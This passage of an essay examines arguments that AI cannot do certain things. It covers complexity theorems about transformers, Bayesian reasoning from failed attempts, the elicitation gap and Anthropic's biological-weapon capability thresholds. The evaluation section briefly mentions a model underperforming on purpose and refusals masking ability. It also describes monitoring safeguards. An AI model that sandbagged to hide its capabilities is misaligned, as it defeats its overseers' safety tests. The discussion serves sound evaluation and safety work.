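4. Therefore, no AI system can do X.

A proof can establish only the first line. The next two are claims about real systems and real tasks, so the conclusion is no more certain than they are.

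Angle trisection shows how easily the second premise can fail. Wantzel's proof assumes an unmarked ruler. Someone who makes two marks on the edge can trisect any angle by sliding the ruler into position, as Archimedes knew. The theorem is still true, but someone with a marked ruler isn't in the class it covers.

The third premise often fails when people invoke the halting problem. The theorem rules out only a program that can correctly decide whether every possible program halts, so it doesn't show that AI can't find all the bugs in one airline's booking system. It also doesn't show that people can do something computers can't, since nobody has shown that people can decide halting in every case.

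Unlike the theorem about matrices, some proofs also depend on an unproved assumption. Many proofs that a task has no fast algorithm assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns formulas with n variables that are each true or false. Trying every combination of values to see whether one makes the formula true takes 2^n attempts. The hypothesis was that, for formulas of a certain simple form, every method takes time that grows exponentially with n. This was itself an impossibility claim, based largely on decades of failure to find a faster method, and Zhou recounts how new algorithms refuted it in 2026. A theorem of the form "if the hypothesis holds, no fast method can do T" is still true, but it no longer gives a reason to think that T is hard.

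### Transformers that write down their working

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved some of the best-known limits on what transformers can compute. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at once. A longer input therefore gets more parallel computation but no more sequential steps.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) assumed that the network's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and showed that a fixed set of simple circuits could then do anything a single pass through the network can. These circuits have a fixed number of layers, and their gates can do little more than count how many of their inputs are on. Complexity theorists call this class of circuits TC⁰.

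Suppose you have five different cups in a row and a list of swaps, such as "exchange the second cup and the fifth", and you have to give the final order. When Merrill and Sabharwal wrote, most complexity theorists believed that TC⁰ circuits can't do this for lists of every length, but nobody had proved it. If those theorists are right, no transformer can do it for every length in a single pass, however it is trained.

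A person could track the cups by writing down their order after each swap, and a language model can do the same. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, and it runs through all its layers again to write the next one. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds to what a slightly idealised transformer can compute. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the steps add little. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model can track the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

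The earlier proof is correct, but it applies to one pass through the network, and a model that writes out its reasoning makes thousands of passes. Someone who concluded in 2023 that language models could never keep track of a long series of changes had the right theorem for the task but applied it to the wrong class of machines, much like someone who applies Wantzel's proof about unmarked rulers to a marked one.

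Theorems from 2025 show more exactly which changes take a machine out of the class. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, by Merrill and Sabharwal, proves that it's enough to let the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input's length. To track the cups, one can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,024 swaps takes ten rounds, and doubling the list adds only one more. Their *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* shows that giving an idealised transformer extra blank tokens to work on leaves it within TC⁰, because the tokens add parallel work but no further steps.

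Applying the positive theorems to real systems also requires evidence beyond the proof. The theorems show that some setting of a network's weights would do the task, but not that training will find it. A model that writes out every step may still lose track of the cups, and the only way to find out is to test it.

### Learning to behave like a person

Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued for a far broader limit in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They set out to prove that nobody can build a system with human-like intelligence by training it on data, because the computation would take an impossible amount of time. If they are right, the limit applies to every learning method, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

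Van Rooij and colleagues describe an imaginary engineer who gets ideal data consisting of situations paired with things a person might do in them. The engineer's method has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves as a person might in new situations. The program only has to beat chance by more than a negligible amount. They call this task AI-by-Learning.

The proof assumes that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists, and uses it to solve another problem. That problem is to decide whether some program of length K or less fits the data perfectly or no program that short does better than chance, given that one of the two is true. One could decide this quickly by running the supposed method on some of the data and testing the program it finds on the rest. If that program beats chance, a perfect program exists, and otherwise it doesn't. But by a theorem that Shuichi Hirahara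 proved in 2022, a fast way to decide this would lead to fast randomised methods for every problem in NP, and hardly any complexity theorist believes such methods exist. So there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't affect this, because algorithms can contradict that hypothesis and still be much too slow to count as fast here.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. Hirahara's theorem shows that no fast method works for all the ways situations and behaviour might be related. Human behaviour is related to situations in only one way, or a narrow range of ways, and the proof does not show that this is one of the hard ones.

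A program that encrypts messages with a secret key can be short, but if the cipher is sound, no fast method can learn to imitate it from examples. There is therefore probably no fast way to learn arbitrary short programs. But people don't choose their words with a cipher, and learning how they choose them may be much easier. The same kind of proof would show that no fast method can learn every possible way of sorting photographs into two groups, yet software easily learns to separate cats from dogs.

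Van Rooij and colleagues stress that their assumptions favour the engineer, who gets perfect data and has to meet a very low standard, and they expect the real problem to be harder. Perfect data do make the task easier. But the proof depends on requiring the method to work for any relation between situations and behaviour, which makes the engineer's task much harder than the real one.

Whether this is a flaw in the proof depends on how one defines AI-by-Learning. If it covers every possible relation, the proof works, but I don't think it supports much of the conclusion about AI, because AI companies face a different task. If it covers only human behaviour, which is the task they do face, the conclusion is unproved, because nobody has shown how to turn Hirahara's hard cases into cases of human behaviour. The theorem covers any method that learns from such data, so the class of machines is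 not the problem.

Guerzhoy names two obstacles to repairing the proof. A repair would need a definition of "human-like" precise enough to prove theorems about. It would also have to account for each learning system's built-in preferences for some patterns over others, which largely determine which data the system can learn from quickly. Meanwhile, language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that writing is only a small part of what people do, but their conclusion suggests that this part should be hard to learn.

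### The brain as a complex system

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further still in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system as capable as a human being, is impossible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning, which in outline is as follows:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
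2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No such model of a complex system is possible.
5. Therefore, AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith mean "impossible" in the strictest sense. They write that a solution cannot exist "for a priori reasons of mathematics", and give the halting problem as an example. They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

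Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith never give a proof like the one for the halting problem. He distinguishes two things they might mean by saying that nobody can model complex systems. The "Epistemic Cannot" means that no currently known mathematics will do it, while the "Logical Cannot" means that no other mathematics could. Landgrebe and Smith assert the Logical Cannot, but their evidence supports only the Epistemic one. For instance, they write that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model".

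They concede that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but say that modelling complex systems would take a revolution greater than the invention of calculus, and that leading figures have ruled this out. Rapaport notes that these figures are the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, and that neither man's opinion is a proof. This is the familiar inference from "nobody has managed it" to "nobody ever will", applied to mathematicians instead of machines, and the "not yet" reply works equally well against it.

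The closest thing to a mathematical argument that Rapaport finds in the book is the claim that any approximate model of a complex system will drift from reality exponentially fast. Weather forecasts have the same problem but are still useful for several days ahead. Rapaport borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, who points out that a balloonist doesn't need to follow every atom of gas in the balloon, because most of that information would only be a distraction.

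Even a proof that nobody can model the brain perfectly would not show that AI is impossible, because AI doesn't require a perfect model. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, which means doing what it does in the same way, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. Two programs that sort a list by different procedures simulate each other without emulating each other. He thinks most AI researchers want only the results. There is also no standard brain to copy. People differ a great deal, and a machine only has to perform within the human range, which includes making mistakes. People's models of the world are imperfect too, so the imperfection of machines' models is not enough reason to expect machines to fail, as Landgrebe and Smith do.

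The book also contains a claim that observation can test. Landgrebe and Smith write that nobody could begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation, taken as a whole. Rapaport remarked in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though he denied that it understood anything. Since then, models have passed for human in conversations of five and fifteen minutes. A strict reader could still require appropriate responses in *any* conversation, of any length, but developers have plainly begun to collect the data.

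## How much failed attempts support the claim

Most impossibility claims about AI are unproven, so the main evidence for them is that people have tried and failed. Failed attempts never confirm such a claim, but they may support it. How much they support it depends on how likely the attempts were to succeed if the task is possible, and on whether "possible" means with today's methods or with any method.

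### Absence of evidence

Some statisticians wear T-shirts with the slogan "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that this can't be literally true, as Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, recounts. Sober's argument uses the law of likelihood, a principle for comparing two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, in the light of some evidence E. If P(E | H) stands for the probability of E when H is true, the law is:

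Evidence E favours hypothesis H₁ over hypothesis H₂ if and only if P(E | H₁) > P(E | H₂), and the ratio of these probabilities measures how strongly E favours H₁.

Suppose an expedition digs for fossils of an animal midway in form between two living species. It is more likely to find one if the animal existed than if it didn't. The chances of finding one and of finding nothing add up to 100%, so finding nothing must be less likely if the animal existed. By the law of likelihood, finding nothing is some evidence that the animal didn't exist.

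A failed search may be very little evidence of absence, which is what Sober thinks the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" means. Suppose a fossil expedition had a 1% chance of finding a fossil of an animal if that animal existed. The probability of finding nothing is then 99% if the animal existed and 100% if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so finding nothing should change hardly anyone's mind.

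Strevens suggests another reading, on which absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence. Evidence is objective in this sense to the extent that scientists agree on the probabilities involved. The chance of missing a fossil of an animal that did exist depends on where the animal lived, what ate it, how its bones might have been preserved and where the expedition dug, and scientists can reasonably disagree about all of these. They will agree that finding no fossil counts against the animal's existence, but not on how much. Finding one is conclusive whatever they think about the other probabilities, because everybody agrees that nobody can find a fossil of an animal that never existed.

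If only objective evidence counts in science, a fruitless search is scientific evidence against an existence claim only if it covers everything. Strevens calls this "a rather extreme doctrine" and aims to interpret the slogan, not to defend it. But the disagreement Strevens describes is familiar from AI. After a hundred failed attempts at a task, a sceptic and an optimist may agree on every result and still disagree about whether anybody had a serious chance of succeeding.

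Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, agrees with Sober that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is usually false, but adds conditions, one of which is that somebody must have looked. A person who never looks for bear tracks around a cabin will see none, whether or not a bear has been there. Similarly, the lack of machines that enjoy strawberries and cream is no evidence that such machines are impossible, because hardly anyone has tried to make one.

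How much a failed attempt supports the claim also depends on what else people know. If a friend staying at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, clean snow is no longer evidence that there was no bear. Some AI tests have the same problem because companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses will score badly whether or not it could have done the task.

### The odds rule

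Stephens points out that this argument shows only that failures support the claim, not by how much. Putting a number on it takes one further quantity. Suppose that if X is possible, each attempt has a probability d of showing it, and that the attempts are independent. If X is impossible, every attempt is certain to fail. So:

P(n failures | X is impossible) = 1

P(n failures | X is possible) = (1 − d)^n

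Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, says that the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of these two numbers:

odds of "impossible" after n failures = odds before × 1/(1 − d)^n

The table shows the probability of "impossible" for someone who begins at even odds.

| Chance that one attempt would show X, if X is possible | After 1 failure | After 10 failures | After 100 failures |
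|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.0% | 50.3% | 52.5% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 52.5% | 73.2% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 74.1% | over 99.99% |
| 30% | 58.8% | 97.3% | over 99.99% |

Ten failures are almost no evidence that X is impossible if d = 0.01, but quite strong evidence if d = 0.3. The probability that X is impossible never reaches 100%, because (1 − d)^n stays above zero for any d below 1. But a single accepted success reduces that probability to zero, because a success cannot happen if X is impossible.

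Turing criticised people for judging all machines by the ones they had seen. Their n was very large, but those machines had almost no memory, so d was close to zero for anything that needs memory.

People who respond to the same failures in the same way can still disagree if they started from different odds. Someone who initially gives "impossible" a 1% chance, then sees ten failures at d = 0.3, should raise that to about 26%. Someone who started at even odds should raise it to about 97%.

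Strevens's worry is about d, because nobody knows its exact value. But people can agree on a useful conclusion without agreeing on that value. If they all accept that d is at least 0.1, they must also accept that fifty independent failures multiply the odds of "impossible" by at least 194. Refusing to count this as scientific evidence would be too strict. But if one person thinks d is 0.3 and another thinks it is 0.0001, the failures do little to bring their views closer, and the two would do better to argue about d.

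The weakest assumption is often that the failed attempts are independent. Suppose that, if X is possible, a particular method has a 30% chance of suiting the task, and that a suitable method works nine times in ten. One failure then raises the probability that X is impossible from 50% to 57.8%. Nine more failures by the same method raise it only to 58.8%, because the first failure already strongly suggested that the method was unsuitable. Ten failures by ten unrelated methods with the same chances would raise it to about 96%.

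A thousand failed runs of one model, or a hundred papers that all use the same simple prompt, may be little more evidence than one failed attempt. The method that lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to 2.25 was outside the family of methods that had held the record, so earlier failures to get that low within the family were poor evidence that it couldn't be done.

### "Never" and "not yet"

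So far, "possible" has covered two quite different situations. X may be possible with the methods people have now, or it may need methods that nobody has invented yet. Suppose someone gives these probabilities before seeing any results:

- X will never be possible: 0.2
- X is possible, but not with present methods: 0.4
- X is possible now: 0.4

Attempts with present methods are certain to fail in the first two cases and have a chance d of succeeding in the third, so failures can only lower the probability of the third case. The table shows how the probabilities of all three cases change.

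| | Never | Not yet | Possible now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attempt | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| After 10 failures with d = 0.01 | 20.8% | 41.6% | 37.6% |
| After 10 failures with d = 0.3 | 32.7% | 65.4% | 1.8% |
| After any number of failures, at most | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% |

However many attempts fail, the probability of "never" cannot rise above one third. "Not yet" started out twice as likely as "never" and stays twice as likely, because both predict the same failures. In general, if "never" starts with probability a and "not yet" with probability b, failures by present methods cannot raise the probability of "never" above a/(a + b). To become 90% sure of "never" on this evidence alone, a person would have to start out thinking it nine times as likely as "not yet".

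This is why the "not yet" reply is so hard to rebut. The failures support "not yet" as much as they support "never", so an optimist can give that reply without ignoring them. The same failures have raised the probability of the bounded claim "no present method can do X" from 60% to nearly 100%. They are good evidence for that claim, and people who use them to support "never" are often relying on the bounded claim's credibility.

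A failed attempt supports "AI will never do this" over "AI can't do this yet" only if the failure was more likely under the first hypothesis. The second hypothesis includes several guesses about what is missing, such as more computing power, better data or a new kind of network. An attempt that tests one of these guesses and fails rules out that guess, which makes "not yet" less likely relative to "never."

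Suppose half of the 0.4 for "not yet" rests on the idea that today's methods would work with a hundred times as much computing. A company then uses that much and fails, though it would certainly have succeeded if the idea were right. Since "possible now" has already been eliminated, this leaves 0.2 for "never" and 0.2 for "not yet", so the probability of "never" rises from one third to one half. A hundred times as many attempts at the old level of computing would have left it at one third. Failure with a substantially different method has the same effect if people had thought that method might be what was missing.

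The pattern of failures is also evidence. Steady improvement with more effort suggests that the task is merely hard. If scores are still no better than guessing after a hundredfold increase in effort, there is more reason to suspect a barrier, although it may stop only one approach.

A good reason to think AI can't do something can support the impossibility claim even without new attempts. For example, physicists reject perpetual motion machines less because so many have failed than because a working one would contradict physics that has succeeded everywhere else. But such reasons can also be wrong, as Bar-Hillel's was for thinking that no program could understand "the box was in the pen".

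### Whether "never" can start above zero

All these calculations begin by giving "never" a probability above zero, but Popper argued that the probability of any open-ended universal claim has to be zero. In an appendix to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he treated such a claim as an endless series of claims about single cases. In this case, the series would say that the first machine doesn't do X, that the second doesn't, and so on. If each claim has probability p and they are independent, the probability that N of them are all true is p^N. With p = 0.999, this is about 37% for a thousand machines and 0.005% for ten thousand. It approaches zero as N grows without limit.

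A claim that starts with zero probability stays there, because zero odds multiplied by any number are still zero. On this view, no number of failures supports "never", which fits Popper's general position that evidence can't make a theory likely. Popper knew that the argument assumes the cases are independent. He defended that assumption by saying that denying it means assuming in advance that the cases are somehow connected, and that logic alone gives no reason to do so.

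Dropping independence doesn't always help. Suppose every machine fails with the same unknown chance, and that before any tests all values of this chance from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the probability that the next N machines also fail is:

(n + 1)/(n + N + 1)

After 99 failures, the next machine is about 99% likely to fail. But there is only a 50% chance that the next 100 all fail, and only a 1% chance that the next 9,900 do. For an endless series, the probability is again zero. The philosopher C. D. Broad pointed this out in 1918.

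The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys, at first with the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch, replied that universal laws must be able to start with a probability above zero. Scientists do become confident of laws by observing instances of them, and they never could if every law began at zero. Even infinitely many possible laws can each start above zero, because one can list them and assign them probabilities such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Jeffreys put the simpler laws first. Popper objected that simpler laws rule out more and so ought to be less probable.

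If half the starting probability goes to "every machine fails" and the other half is spread evenly over the possible chances of failure, as before, then the probability of n failures is 1 under the first half and 1/(n + 1) under the second. So n failures multiply the odds of "every machine fails" by n + 1. After 99 failures, the claim has a probability of 100/101, or about 99%, whereas it stayed at zero when all the starting probability was spread evenly.

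Jeffreys seems to have the stronger argument, because giving "no machine ever does X" a probability of zero isn't a neutral starting point. Its negation, "some machine does X," would then have a probability of 1, and we would have to be certain of it before anybody had built anything. That would be an odd thing to believe about a machine that puts out more energy than it takes in.

But Jeffreys's reply shows only that "never" may start with a probability above zero, without establishing what that probability should be. The 99% also depends on treating future machines as further samples of the kind people have already tested, which anyone who says "not yet" denies. If later machines may differ in the ways that matter, the 99 failures support a claim about present methods, and the limit of a/(a + b) still applies to "never".

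### The elicitation gap

A claim about a single existing model doesn't depend on future machines, but d can still be low. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a system's best performance, through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance they got and the best the system could have given.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on governing offensive uses of AI, concludes that a developer's own test of a model's abilities gives only a lower bound on them. A developer's failure to get a model to do something doesn't show that the model can't do it, because someone with better tools, more computing power or a better feel for the model may succeed.

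Gringras and Salahshoor found in an audit that researchers usually test weaker models than the best available. They also cite Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, for the observation that models which fail with a bare prompt and no tools often succeed with more help. They argue that a report that leaves out what help the model had describes the test set-up more than the model.

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured a gap of this kind in small open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. They first compared the internal activity of a larger model, Qwen1.5-14B, on a set of questions with and without a prompt to reason step by step. The average difference was a "direction", a pattern of activity that goes with step-by-step reasoning. They then translated this pattern for the smaller Qwen1.5-7B and added it to that model's internal activity as it answered.

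The smaller model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 8.0% to 20.1% with no change to its weights and no instruction to reason step by step. A version of the same model further trained to follow instructions scored 18.2%, even with a step-by-step prompt. A tester who set a pass mark of 15% and stopped at the first result would have reported that the model couldn't reach it.

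The 8.0% is a low starting point, since an ordinary request to reason step by step might have closed some of the gap. A second experiment is less open to that objection. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B-Base with its further-trained version and applied the difference to the larger Qwen3-14B-Base. The larger model's score on the mathematics questions in AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, rose from 61.1% to 71.3%. The further-trained version of the 14B model scored 67.8%, so even the developer's own training had not produced the best score this base model could reach.

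These gaps are probably not the same size in the leading models, which are far larger and have already had extensive further training. The method also needs access to a model's internal activity, which people who use a closed model over the internet don't have. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that its success depended on what the model had learned in its initial training, and that it strengthened existing abilities rather than adding new ones. Some failures do mean that the ability is absent, but we can't tell which ones from the score alone.

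Testers can roughly estimate d by trying their methods on abilities they already know a model has. If the methods bring out only half of those, failing to bring out some other ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The evidence is stronger if they bring out nearly all of them, though the known abilities are probably the easier ones to find. A model might also underperform on purpose, which would make d lower than this check suggests.

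### Ruling a capability out

For dangerous tasks, the impossibility claim is reassuring. A company about to release a model would like to know that the model can't help somebody make a biological weapon. This claim covers one named model with whatever prompts and tools anyone may give it, so no number of failed attempts can confirm it, and the company has to decide what to do without that confirmation.

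Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling the most serious risks from its models, dealt with this by setting the burden of proof in advance. According to the company's May 2025 announcement, the policy required stricter safeguards when a model reached a certain level of ability, and also when Anthropic had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. An unclear result therefore required the stricter safeguards, and Anthropic could keep its ordinary ones only if it had good evidence that the model couldn't do the dangerous task.

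The level in question was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic scientific education. Anthropic had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be far enough below it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could no longer rule out this ability in its next major model, Claude Opus 4. The model did clearly better on some tasks used as proxies for the dangerous one, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested before.

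Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, although it had not determined that the model was dangerous enough to need them. It said it might relax them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. The safeguards included stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, and separate models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous information. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level of safeguards.

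Proxy tasks help explain why a capability can become harder to rule out before anyone has shown that it exists. Suppose that anyone who could do the dangerous task could also do some easier part of it. If a model clearly fails the easier part after serious elicitation, that is good evidence that it can't do the whole task. Once the model passes, testers can no longer use this argument, but they haven't shown that the model can do the rest. They then need harder and slower tests. Anthropic noted that it takes longer to determine a model's status as it gets closer to a threshold.

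The odds rule suggests why the company would want a wide margin. Suppose testers begin at even odds that a model has a dangerous ability, and ten independent teams, each with a 30% chance of finding it if it is there, find nothing. The chance that the model has the ability is then about 2.7%. That would be low enough to ignore for an ability such as writing legal briefs, but it might not be for one involving weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. The tests also come before release, and users will keep finding new prompts and tools afterwards. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends that developers state the conditions of their tests and, if they plan to publish a model's weights, do the elicitation before release, because they will have no control over the model afterwards.

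*Section 2*, an unofficial summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a new version of the company's policy from February 2026 that puts less weight on whether a model is strictly above or below a threshold and more on the overall risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, shows that by September the company was treating two biological and chemical thresholds differently from each other.

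The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes it, and assumed that this one did. The test results gave little reason to assume otherwise. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 that the company had set as the level worth noting. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. On a test of evading the checks that companies make on orders for synthetic DNA, it met every criterion for only one of ten viruses, but Anthropic doubted that this test was a good guide to real success and planned to drop it.

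The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns replacing the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a *new* weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model didn't cross it. It relied mainly on failures that human testers had seen. The model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only experts would catch.

For some of these tests, the company used a version of the model that it had trained to be helpful without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have made the model look less able than it was. This removes most of the problem of a model failing to show what it can do, although even that version occasionally refused or did badly on dangerous tasks.

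Experts rated the models' help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer. No expert had yet given any model a 4, but the evidence was fairly thin in places. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With ratings this far apart, a failure to find top-level help may reflect how an expert used the model as much as what it could do.

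In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert on language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The two teams with specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher than the three teams of generalists. But the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise is better evidence that a model can replace some expertise than that it cannot, though protecting a crop is a different task from making a weapon.

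Anthropic kept its extra biological safeguards in place even though it judged that the model fell short of CB-2, so it was not relying on the impossibility claim alone. That seems sensible, because much of the support for the claim came from a few people's ratings. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new weapons, so a model described as "below CB-2" in September may have been held to a slightly different standard from one described that way in the spring.

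In November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again decided that CB-2 had not been reached. According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but none of the teams' reports had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but is not convinced that the method would detect a real crossing in advance. If each model is only a little better than the last, there may be no obvious point at which testers should decide that CB-2 has been reached.

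Mowshowitz disputes a different decision, that the model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. In September, Anthropic ruled this out for Mythos 5.1 partly because it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Shortly before the release of 5.2, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The two measures may not be exactly the same, but if they are close, an estimate that runs up to 3 cannot rule out a doubling.

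Mowshowitz also asks what higher score on the biological tests would have led Anthropic to decide the model had reached CB-2. The company publishes a threshold of 0.80 for the virology tasks, so anyone can see when a model passes it. Without a similar threshold for CB-2, outsiders can't tell which results would have refuted the claim that the model falls short.

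## What a long-open challenge shows

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, stood open for 167 years. Such a record can suggest that a challenge is impossible, or at least beyond any machine we are likely to see. The strength of that evidence depends on how much work went into those years and on the chance of a solution in a typical year, which nobody knows.

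### The yearly chance of a solution

Let h be the yearly chance of a solution for a challenge that will fall eventually, and suppose for now that h is known and never changes. If the chance is spread evenly over the year, then:

P(still open after t years | will fall eventually) = e^(−ht)

If nobody will ever solve a challenge, it is certain to still be open after t years. By the odds rule, t years without a solution therefore multiply by e^(ht) the odds that nobody will ever solve it. With h = 5% and t = 50, the factor is e^2.5, or about 12, so someone who began at even odds would now be 92% sure that nobody will ever solve it.

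That is too confident, because nobody knows h. Fifty years of failure might mean that the challenge is impossible, but they might also mean that h is 1% and not 5%, and the calculation ruled that out by assumption. To allow for it, we can spread our belief over many values of h. A convenient choice is an exponential distribution with mean m = 5%, which makes low values likelier than high ones. It gives a 63% chance that h is below 5% and a 14% chance that it is above 10%. Averaging e^(−ht) over this distribution gives:

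P(still open after t years | will fall eventually) = 1/(1 + mt)

The odds of "never" now grow only by a factor of 1 + mt, which is 3.5 after fifty years. A person who started at even odds would then be 78% sure of "never".

| Years unsolved | Odds of "never" multiplied by, if h is known to be 5% | Odds of "never" multiplied by, if h is unknown with mean 5% | Chance of a solution next year, if h is unknown and the challenge will fall |
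|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.2% |
| 50 | 12 | 3.5 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 148 | 6 | 0.8% |
| 167 | about 4,200 | 9.4 | 0.5% |

The last column falls because each unsolved year is also evidence that h is low. If h were known to be 5%, the chance of a solution in the next year would stay at 4.9% no matter how long the challenge had been open.

### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a similar rule in the eighteenth century and famously applied it to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After n trials with s successes, his rule of succession puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at (s + 1)/(n + 2). If each of fifty unsolved years counts as a failed trial, the chance of a solution in the next year is 1/52, or 1.9%. Like Broad's calculation, the rule assumes at the start that all chances of success are equally likely. Zabell (1989) traces the long debate over the rule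 and points out that its usual derivation brings in infinity, which is unnecessary and can mislead.

When a challenge is open all the time, it isn't obvious what counts as one trial. Counting fifty years as 600 months raises the forecast chance of success in the next year only slightly, from 1.92% to 1.96%. But on Laplace's assumption, n failures multiply the odds of "never" by n + 1, so the same period multiplies them by 51 if counted in years and by 601 if counted in months. Evidence about a mathematical problem can't depend on the choice of calendar unit.

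Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, changed the rule so that its result doesn't depend on the unit of time. If something hasn't happened in T years, their version gives it a t/(T + t) chance of happening in the next t years. A challenge that has been open for fifty years therefore has about a 2% chance of being met in the next year and a 50% chance in the next fifty.

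The exponential model gives t/(20 + T + t), so a mean of 5% has the same effect as adding twenty years of failure. As the mean increases, those extra years shrink toward zero and the result approaches Sevilla and Erdil's formula. But the factor 1 + mt also grows without limit, because someone who expected a solution almost at once would treat even one year without it as very strong evidence of "never". Their formula is therefore useful for forecasting when a challenge will be solved only if one already believes that it will be, and it can't be used to justify that belief or reject it.

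*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* lists two further problems. The first is that Laplace's rule gives an unprecedented event a 50% chance of happening in the first period, which is usually far too high. The exponential model avoids this, giving 4.8% for the first year. The second is that every formula above treats one year as much like another, although technology improves.

### Counting effort instead of years

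A year in which nobody works on a problem is a weak test. In the 1859 paper containing his hypothesis, Riemann wrote that he had put the search for a proof aside "after some fleeting vain attempts". It would be odd to count the next year, when he worked on other things, as equal to a year of full-time work by hundreds of specialists.

The model is easy to repair by letting t stand for effort, measured in years of work at the old pace, and keeping everything else the same. A challenge that has been open for fifty years and will eventually be met has a 1.4% chance of being met next year if the old pace continues. If the next year brings ten times the usual effort, the chance is 10/80, or 12.5%. If it brings as much effort as the previous fifty years together, the chance is 50/120, or about 42%. So two people can agree on the model and on how long the problem has been open, yet give forecasts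 that differ by a factor of thirty because they expect different amounts of work.

AI has made this more than a hypothetical. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 took millions of dollars of computing across 10,000 agents. Nobody can say exactly how many years of human work that equals, but it was done in less than fifty years.

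Counting effort still assumes that new work is more of the same, which is false when the method changes. Suppose half of the challenges that will eventually be met can be met with existing methods, at a rate that follows the exponential model, and the other half need methods that nobody has invented. Fifty years of failure then multiply the odds that a challenge will never be met by only 1.6, and further failure with existing methods cannot raise that factor above 2.

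Among challenges that will eventually be met but are still open after fifty years, 78% need a new method, up from 50% at the start, because the others tend to be met sooner. A challenge's age is therefore no reason to expect a really new method to fail on it, since older challenges are more likely to have needed one.

The claim that AI cannot solve a famous problem went untested for most of the time the problem has been open. No machine could have attempted the Riemann hypothesis in 1859 or for more than a century afterwards, so those years are evidence about human mathematicians.

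### Three old problems that fell in 2026

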